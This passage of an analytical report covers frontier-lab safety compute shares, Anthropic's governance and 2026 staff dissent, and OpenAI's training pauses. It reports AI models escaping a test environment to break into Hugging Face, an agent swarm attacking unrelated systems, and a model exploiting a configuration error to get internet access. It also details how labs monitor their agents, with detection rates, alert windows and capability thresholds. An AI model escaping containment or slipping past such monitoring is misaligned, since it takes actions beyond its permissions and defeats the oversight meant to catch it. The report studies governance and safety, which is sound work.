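If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of that half would be 3% of the total. At the spending rate that You estimated for the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, that would be about $1.2 billion a year. This conversion is rough, because a share of chip use need not equal a share of spending. For comparison, OpenAI's promise to Superalignment was potentially worth more than $1 billion over four years. Anthropic's safety budget can therefore be very large even if it is a small share of the company's spending.

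The base also matters when comparing the two companies. Superalignment reportedly got 1% to 2% of all OpenAI's compute, so the comparable Anthropic figure is its share of all compute, about 3%, rather than the 6%. Even that 3% covers safety work across the whole company, while OpenAI's figure covers one team. The gap between the companies may therefore be much narrower than it first looks.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Their lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, with most of the rest serving customers. Counting all the "other research" as safety research, the lab could truthfully report any of these shares:

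| What the lab counts | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Safety research, out of all compute | 4% |
| Safety research, out of research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers, out of all compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers, out of research compute plus classifiers | 11% |

A lab could also raise safety's share of its research compute without giving safety researchers any more compute. If this lab cut capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and used the freed chips to serve customers, safety's share would rise from 6% to 17%. That might still make the world safer, because it would slow capability research.

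### Work that serves both purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of work on human preferences that Amodei's team began at OpenAI in 2017. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, said the technique began as a safety project to stop chatbots producing garbage and turned out to be what made them good. "Alignment and safety really go hand in hand with capabilities," he said in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

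If OpenAI had published a safety share in 2017, it would probably have counted the work on this method as safety research. Anthropic's rule would now exclude the same work because its contribution to products is well known. The classification depends on what people know at the time, so some of the work in the 6% may later turn out to have advanced capabilities. Even a conservative figure can therefore overstate how much compute goes only to safety.

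Moskovitz's argument is also too broad. If safety and capability always went together, a lab could call every training run safety research, and measuring a safety share would be pointless. His team's job is to turn compute into smarter models, which may make the argument more appealing to him.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that regulators or companies could use to restrict capability research. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. The simplest rule would be to count everything a lab does as capability research, but then a lab that had used up its allowance could not use its remaining compute for safety research. They also think it matters little how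 a lab classifies work that uses hardly any compute.

Anthropic's rule errs in the same direction, which makes it hard to inflate the 6% with ordinary product work. But nobody outside the company can tell how much compute goes to work that serves both purposes. If that work used another 4% of research compute, a generous count of safety research would come to 10%, and if it used another 30%, the count would be 36%. Anthropic could narrow the argument by publishing separate figures for safety only, capability only, and both.

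A narrow definition might also distort the research. If people judge a lab by the share of compute it devotes to safety alone, its managers have a reason to prefer projects with no use in a product, even when a method that helps both safety and products would make the models safer sooner. Researchers working on such methods would lose one of their better arguments for chips.

### People and attention

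Anthropic argues that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute doesn't reflect all of the company's safety effort. This is plausible for several kinds of research. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, can spend months studying a model that another team has already trained. Evaluations need people to design tests and judge whether a strange answer is a warning sign or a harmless mistake.

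Human attention is scarce in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 20,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. With more compute, Anthropic could flag more transcripts, but that alone would not give people more time to read them.

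Staff numbers would be a useful check on the compute figure, but no count of Anthropic's safety staff appears to be public. Anthropic describes the purposes of its research teams, which include Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts, and a Frontier Red Team that studies dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These descriptions give little indication of the teams' size, and some safety work probably happens inside the teams that build models. Staff numbers can't be estimated from payroll either, because Epoch AI could not separate staffing from other expenses in its breakdown of Anthropic's spending.

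Even with a headcount, the compute figure would be ambiguous. If a lab had 100 researchers, and the 20 who worked on safety shared 6% of the research compute, each of them would have about a quarter as much compute as each of the other researchers. This could mean that safety research needs less compute or that the lab gives it too little. The number of requests the lab refused, and what the researchers had wanted to run, would help show which is true.

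There is some evidence that resources are scarce within Anthropic's safety work. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects, part of its safety roadmap, from mid-May to the end of September. It wanted to use the resources for another roadmap goal that it thought would do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic did not specify whether the resources were chips, money or people. A larger share of the company's resources for safety might ease this competition between two safety projects, but a shared commitment to safety could not settle it.

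Researchers also face limits that compute only partly relieves. Moskovitz said that "running a controlled experiment is hard" because so many things change at once. He also described how a frontier lab may pass over an interesting question because the answer would be less useful for making Claude smarter. That standard is sensible for a scaling team, but many safety experiments would fail it, so they depend on getting compute from someone who uses a different standard.

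### Is 6% too little?

Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safe, but for every chip-hour the company counted as safety research, nearly 16 went to its other research and development. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The compute ratio makes this accusation harder to dismiss, although the accusation is about Anthropic's whole strategy.

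The 6% also bears on whether capability research leaders who share the safety goal will give up chips for safety research. In the earlier example, where returns rise with the square root of compute, a team that valued the other agenda a quarter as much as its own would leave that agenda about 6% of the compute. This would reflect poorly on Anthropic if both kinds of research needed chips equally, but if safety research needs far fewer, Anthropic's leaders could value it highly and still give it 6%.

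Besides its conservative count and safety's smaller need for chips, Anthropic defends its figures by noting that it would expect them to shift, presumably towards safety, if labs coordinated on pacing. This implies that competition partly determines the current share, and that Anthropic would choose a different one if its rivals slowed down too.

How much would it cost Anthropic to move first? If research compute grows as fast as the company's compute spending, about fourfold a year, doubling the safety share to 12% would cut the rest of research from 94% to 88%, and growth would make up the difference in

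ln(94/88) / ln 4 ≈ 0.048 years,

or about 17 days. For a company that thinks the stakes are enormous, that looks cheap.

Losing 17 days would matter more if Anthropic's lead over its rivals is tiny. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, expects the company to end up with a lead of less than a month, and 17 days would be more than half of that. The extra chips would also do little good if the safety teams had no experiments ready to run on them.

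CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. A low safety share today would make sense under that plan. A year at 6% adds up to only about three weeks of Anthropic's total research compute, so devoting all of it to safety for one month would provide more. But a month is very little time for research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, and the plan fails if Anthropic has lost its lead by the time it wants to use it.

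Whether 6% is enough also depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. A modest share of a very large budget might be enough in the first case, but doubling the share might not help much in the second, because nobody would know which experiments to run.

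Outsiders can't yet confirm the 6%. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor figures like it, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants auditors to verify such reports at every frontier lab. Even with access, evaluators may not be able to publish all they find. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, and a single percentage should be easier to release than the evidence behind it.

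Anthropic reported the 6% as a measurement and did not promise to maintain it, so a fall to 4% would break no commitment. But its safety researchers could cite the published figure when asking why the share had fallen, without leaking anything. OpenAI promised Leike's team a much larger share, but the team had no published figure to compare with that promise.

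## Anthropic: the claim of unity and the dissent of 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after years of quarrels among its executives, and Amodei has tried to prevent the same thing at his own company. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure Anthropic has a good culture. The company had about 2,500 people by then, too many for him to follow every training run and product launch.

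Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour. He brings a three- or four-page document, goes through topics such as the models in training, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. Staff call these talks Dario Vision Quests, a name he tried and failed to get rid of. He also writes a lot in a Slack channel, often about worries that staff have raised in internal surveys. He said he avoids corporate language in both places because he wants a reputation for telling staff the truth.

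Amodei said that as some other AI companies have grown, he has seen "decoherence and people fighting each other", though he didn't name the companies. At Anthropic, he said, people think of themselves as one team and trust that their colleagues are there for the right reason. He described them as sharing the mission but arguing about how best to accomplish it.

In terms of the economic models, Amodei claims that Anthropic's staff share a goal and trust each other's motives, but not that they share beliefs. They could therefore still fight about what works, though perhaps less bitterly.

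Maintaining this kind of unity takes staff time. If everyone attended, a one-hour talk every two weeks would use 1.25% of an 80-hour fortnight, equal to the work of about 31 full-time employees in a company of 2,500. That is worthwhile if it prevents a few long disputes. Senior executives' time is harder to replace, and Rao, the finance chief, spends a similar share of his on compute.

Amodei was describing his own work, and Anthropic's staff surveys are not public. Decisions that require the company to give something up are better evidence that its leaders are sincere. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the US government's condition that its models be available for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to *Anthropic's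 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute may have strengthened staff trust in the leadership, but it also gave employees a common opponent, which can unite people temporarily even if they distrust their leaders.

### Recruits who already agree

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because they liked one of its responsible practices. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this process of pulling rivals towards better behaviour a "Race to the Top".

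Recruiting this way should keep friction low until Anthropic drops a practice that people joined for.

Amodei still thinks, as he did at OpenAI, that safety research needs capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently as agents. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A safety researcher who accepted this argument in 2023 had little reason to resent the next big training run. But once models are good enough to study, a safety researcher gains less from a better one and more from extra time. Amodei used the argument this way in the same essay to call for a slowdown.

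SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The gap with OpenAI supports Amodei's account. But DeepMind kept nearly as many people as part of Google, whose main business is advertising, so a lab apparently doesn't need Anthropic's culture to retain its staff. The figures also cover early recruits, whose shares were rising quickly in value, and they predate the disputes of 2026.

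All seven of Anthropic's founders were also still with the company when it filed its prospectus in October 2026, nearly six years after they left OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had lost several co-founders, including Musk, Sutskever and Schulman.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its prospectus set out five classes of share, which give different groups power over different decisions. The table combines Anthropic's description of these classes with Lichtenberg's (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

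| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders own some too | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
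| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to help keep the company to its public purpose. In October it had four: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. None made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

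*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), explains that trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. A researcher who thought 6% of research compute was too little for safety would get little immediate help from them. The trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule Amodei.

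The founders' power does not depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%, and all seven own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The pledge weakens their financial reason to put revenue ahead of safety, though the shares they keep would still be worth a fortune.

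The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same way as those of the public's Class A shares, and the founders lose their majority to the investors whom the arrangement normally keeps from power. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle disputes in private, so outsiders will probably learn little about their disagreements from how they vote. The share lapses if the number of founders in the group stays below three for 90 days.

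As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the employees' shares are unusual because they allow employees to overrule the Trust if they act together with the founders. OpenAI's staff exercised a similar power informally in November 2023, when they forced the board to take Altman back. Anthropic's employees could help the founders defeat the Trust whether it was damaging the company or slowing it down for good reasons. Many of them would have money at stake, because their ordinary shares would lose value if growth stalled. Popular AI describes the matters on which employees can vote as "specified protections", which doesn't suggest that they have any say over compute or research priorities.

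### The dropped promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Under the policy, the company would pause if the safeguards for the next level of danger were not ready. A practice like this might attract the recruits Amodei describes.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also added a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead.

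There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that has promised to stop when its safeguards are inadequate puts heavy pressure on the people who judge whether they are adequate. If it would never really stop, it does better to admit this than to persuade staff to stretch the definitions. The objection is that people had joined Anthropic, and outsiders had decided how much to trust it, partly on the basis of a promise that the company withdrew when keeping it looked likely to hurt its business.

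The change may also have increased internal lobbying. Under the old policy, a safety researcher who wanted a pause had to show that a model had crossed a threshold and that the required safeguards were missing. Under the new one, she has to convince the leadership that the benefits of a delay outweigh the commercial cost. Milgrom's advice about limiting discretion doesn't clearly favour either version, since a pause matters greatly to the company as well as to its staff. But the new policy gives staff more reason to lobby Amodei personally.

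Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation the same month, shortly after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, overstates his seniority, since his team was one of several working on safety. According to NDTV's summary, he cited conflicts over values and warned of several global crises. He also wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

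He announced his exit about two weeks before Anthropic published the weaker policy, though people often mention the two together. He may have known the change was coming. But he gave up AI for poetry and worried about crises well beyond AI, so the policy was probably not his only concern, and his exit is weak evidence of a dispute over strategy.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's complaint was much more specific. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pre-training, so his job was to make models more capable. On 8 September 2026 he resigned in a series of posts on X, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and said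 he was leaving the industry.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. At Anthropic, he said, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (Paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, adds that Coxon thought a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also objected to a private company taking such a momentous step on its own authority.

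The next day he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would come later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help people justify pushing ahead.

Coxon's posts and the interview are compatible, because a company can follow all its safety procedures and still be acting irresponsibly if nobody should be running the project. He objected to the race itself. He did not complain, as Leike's colleagues at OpenAI had, that the company had refused him chips or broken a promise to his team, so a larger budget for safety research would not by itself have answered his objection.

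Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, by his own account. Paddo repeats a report that he joined in July, which would make his time there even shorter. Either way, he saw little of how the company behaves over time. But what he said went against his financial interests, since he left two months before his first shares would have vested and still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

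The charge that executives hide their fears fits Anthropic less well than he implied. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", though that wording is milder than Amodei's own estimate.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and, as Stanciuc quotes him, was "not clearly on track to". According to Paddo, two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account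 "broadly accurate".

Paddo argues that these replies turned one man's claim into a disclosure by the company's own people. This is right for the claim about what researchers believe, but Hubinger did not endorse everything in the thread. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, so he does not obviously agree that it is acting irresponsibly.

Hubinger's extinction estimate was compatible with what his chief executive had already said. It was harder for him to admit that the company had no plan for its central problem, especially with a stock market listing on the way.

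Coxon and Hubinger held similar views of the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. A pre-training researcher who comes to believe that more capable models are dangerous will see his daily work as adding to the danger, while an alignment researcher with the same belief can see his own work as part of the remedy, even if he dislikes what the rest of the company is doing. Safety staff might therefore tolerate a strategy that drives worried capability researchers away, and a lab that looked for dissent only in its safety teams would miss this. Coxon could perhaps have asked to change teams, but he left the industry, which suggests that he didn't think safety work at a frontier lab was enough to justify staying.

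### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as Paddo quotes him.

In the essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent the time on alignment.

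His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
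3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted to pace training, not halt it, so that there was enough time to make each model safe. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, and he did not want private companies deciding such things alone. Amodei left Anthropic to set its own pace until governments or other labs joined in.

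Amodei's views were probably moving before Coxon quit, and the resignation may have affected the timing of his essay more than its content. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and pointed out that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei borrowed their phrase for the title of his essay.

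Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the AI industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company has a selfish reason to favour a limit on everyone's speed, because the limit would preserve its lead. A delay that the leader imposes only on itself is much harder to explain by that motive.

Paddo wrote the day after the essay that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That fairly described the CNN remark, but Anthropic has since done several things that did cost something. It began working with embedded evaluators. In late November Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training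 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The earlier estimate was that doubling the safety share of Anthropic's research compute would delay the rest of its research by about 17 days. Anthropic accepted a delay about two and a half times as long when it postponed the run, though the two kinds of delay aren't quite the same. The delay to other research is therefore probably not the only reason Anthropic hasn't moved more compute to safety. Postponing the run also freed chips for a while, which could have gone to safety experiments, customers or other capability research.

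Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. If the company trained such a model every three months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time. As Lotz describes the rule, it does not restrict safety research, so safety teams could use the new model two weeks before capability researchers. Few safety researchers at any lab have had such an advantage, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whose experiments should get more chips.

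A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own except by admitting evaluators. These steps go further than he expected, but he also pointed out a conflict that the new rules don't remove. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. In September Amodei had written that labs should pursue self-improving AI very carefully, "if at all". An employee trying to work out which experiments the company wants most could get different answers from the prospectus and from what Amodei wrote.

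Anthropic's decision to postpone a major training run alone in 2026 also looks odd, because its February policy rewrite had dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Its leaders evidently can use their discretion in favour of safety. But staff who wanted the delay got it because Amodei and his colleagues agreed with them, and those staff can't count on the next decision going the same way.

### Did unity fail?

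Critics of Anthropic see the resignations as evidence that its unity was always superficial. The head of one safety team and a pre-training researcher resigned publicly within seven months of each other. A senior alignment researcher said the company had no plan for superintelligence, and the leadership had withdrawn a central safety promise. Coxon also took his case straight to the public. According to Paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently decided that arguing inside the company was not enough.

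But two people are less than 0.1% of a company of 2,500. SignalFire's retention figure implies that about 10% of Anthropic's early recruits left each year. At the company's 2026 size, that rate would mean about 250 departures a year, nearly all of them quiet. Some of those people may have shared Coxon's objections, and others may have wanted a different job. Fortune counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements across the frontier labs since 2023, so Anthropic was not alone. There was also no sign of a faction. Sharma and Coxon left separately and neither announced a competitor, whereas Amodei left OpenAI with nearly a dozen colleagues and a plan for a rival company.

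Anthropic's defenders can point out that staff disagreed in public, apparently without harm. Hubinger, Marks and Benton used their own names, and there are no reports that the company punished them. Amodei then agreed with Coxon on most points. If researchers can publicly call a colleague's warning accurate, they can presumably raise objections in a meeting.

This is a fairly easy test of tolerance, though. Anthropic's chief executive talks about a 10% to 25% chance of disaster, so an employee who says that AI might kill everyone is expressing the majority view, or at least the boss's. Li and Van den Steen's work on social norms suggests that real dissent at Anthropic would mean saying that the danger is exaggerated, or that the company should stop training frontier models. If an employee argued publicly for Coxon's temporary ban and still got promotions and compute two years later, that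 would be much better evidence that disagreement is safe.

The facts fit best with a third account, in which Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about what Anthropic should do. A little algebra shows how people can share nearly all their beliefs and still reach opposite conclusions. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic and its rivals all carry on. If Anthropic stops and its rivals continue, the risk is q. If Anthropic stops and the others follow, it is r. Let c be the chance that they would follow. Stopping lowers the risk when

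c · r + (1 − c) · q < p,

which, if q is greater than p and p is greater than r, means

c > (q − p)/(q − r).

If p = 15%, q = 20% and r = 5%, stopping is the safer choice when the chance that others would follow is more than one in three. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should therefore keep building, while someone who accepts the same three values but puts it at 50% should stop.

The same formula helps explain why so many people could sign the July statement, because better tools for verifying a slowdown would raise c, which is good for both camps. On a more hostile view, q is no higher than p because Anthropic's presence makes the race faster without making it safer, so Anthropic should stop even if nobody follows. Coxon's public remarks don't make clear which of these positions he holds.

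Amodei's estimate of c deserves some suspicion, because a low one allows Anthropic to keep growing, and most of its staff own or expect to own its shares. The estimate could still be right, since rivals might carry on. But a company could easily talk itself into this belief, and listening to the chief executive's reasoning for an hour every two weeks may make it harder for staff to notice if it has.

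None of the public dissent at Anthropic in 2026 was about one team taking another's chips, but Amodei's new rules could change that. Capability researchers who think every delay helps a less careful rival now have to wait six weeks for a training run and two weeks for a new model, and they can appeal to the company's mission as sincerely as Coxon did.

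## OpenAI's training pauses and staff pressure in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important research in the second half of 2026. The first halt followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives had to decide how much research to give up while engineers rebuilt the defences, and which work to restart first.

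### What stopped in August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each job before restarting it. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

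OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, is the fullest account of the first halt. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra remained on hold. Smaller training runs, product work and most other research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

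OpenAI's leaders formally had the final say. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Pachocki and Brockman announced the reinforcement learning pause on social media.

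But the leaders had also limited their own choices to some extent. Under the framework, a model that reaches the critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Nobody had to persuade Altman that dangerous hacking ability was a reason to slow down. The only question was whether Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI acted as if it had.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally. In mid-August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. By early September Anthropic had announced a training pause too, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the rule that slowed Astra may not apply in the same form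 to later models.

Altman told TIME that, as part of the pause, OpenAI had also redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. He gave no figures, so it is impossible to say how much safety's share rose or whether the increase was temporary.

When work restarted in August 2026, OpenAI had few research environments that met the new security standard, and it moved safety and alignment jobs into them first. Two years earlier, executives had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI now gave safety researchers priority without setting a percentage of compute for them. However, that priority would matter little once the backlog cleared, and safety teams would then depend on the ordinary allocation again.

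### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, or nearly $14 million a day. At that rate, even the high estimate would pay for only about 26 hours of research and development compute.

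Idle chips could have cost much more. Leaving all its research chips unused for two weeks would have cost OpenAI about $190 million at its 2024 rate of spending. Most research continued, though, and the company could give some of the freed chips to other teams. But its spending has grown since 2024, and the largest run stayed on hold for more than two weeks.

The main drawback of the pauses was probably lost time. eWeek quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". The US government was not going to make rivals stop too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

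OpenAI concluded that labs should slow down under common rules. By December it was proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards at each threshold before going further. OpenAI cited its own pause as a decision that had set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Having just lost several weeks, it had a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, although the rule might still be a good one.

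### Twenty percent of what?

The August changes also made training permanently more expensive. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose.

Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces, and they pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

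OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference because the model attempts a task many times. Training then adjusts the model according to how well each attempt went, a step that doesn't count as inference.

Suppose the attempts use 60% of a training run's compute and OpenAI monitors all of them. Monitoring then adds 20% of 60%, or 12%, to the compute the run needs. If monitored inference of every kind uses a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring adds 5% to the company's total. OpenAI said the overhead varied widely between workloads, so neither figure is an estimate for the company. Constantin reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

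Compute spent on monitoring only superficially resembles the 20% that OpenAI promised for alignment in 2023. Researchers can use a research budget for experiments they choose, including ones unrelated to the current model, while monitoring has to run on whatever the capability teams decide to train. If those teams double the amount of monitored work, monitoring uses twice as much compute, but researchers get no additional compute to study how to control a future model.

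Monitoring a training run should not count as safety research. When OpenAI stops a run, it no longer spends anything on monitoring that run. A research budget would remain, and safety researchers might need it most then, to find out what had gone wrong. Monitoring does produce records that they can study, so it may help research indirectly.

Monitoring has an advantage over the 2023 promise, though, because it comes automatically with the work. An executive who approves a training run also approves its monitoring, so the safety team doesn't have to compete for chips every quarter. The remaining disputes are likely to be about which work must be monitored. A team that wants to avoid the overhead has a reason to argue that its model falls just below the Sol threshold, or that its experiment doesn't really use tools.

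### The September halt

The second halt was shorter but broader, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped the work after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company gave these details in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

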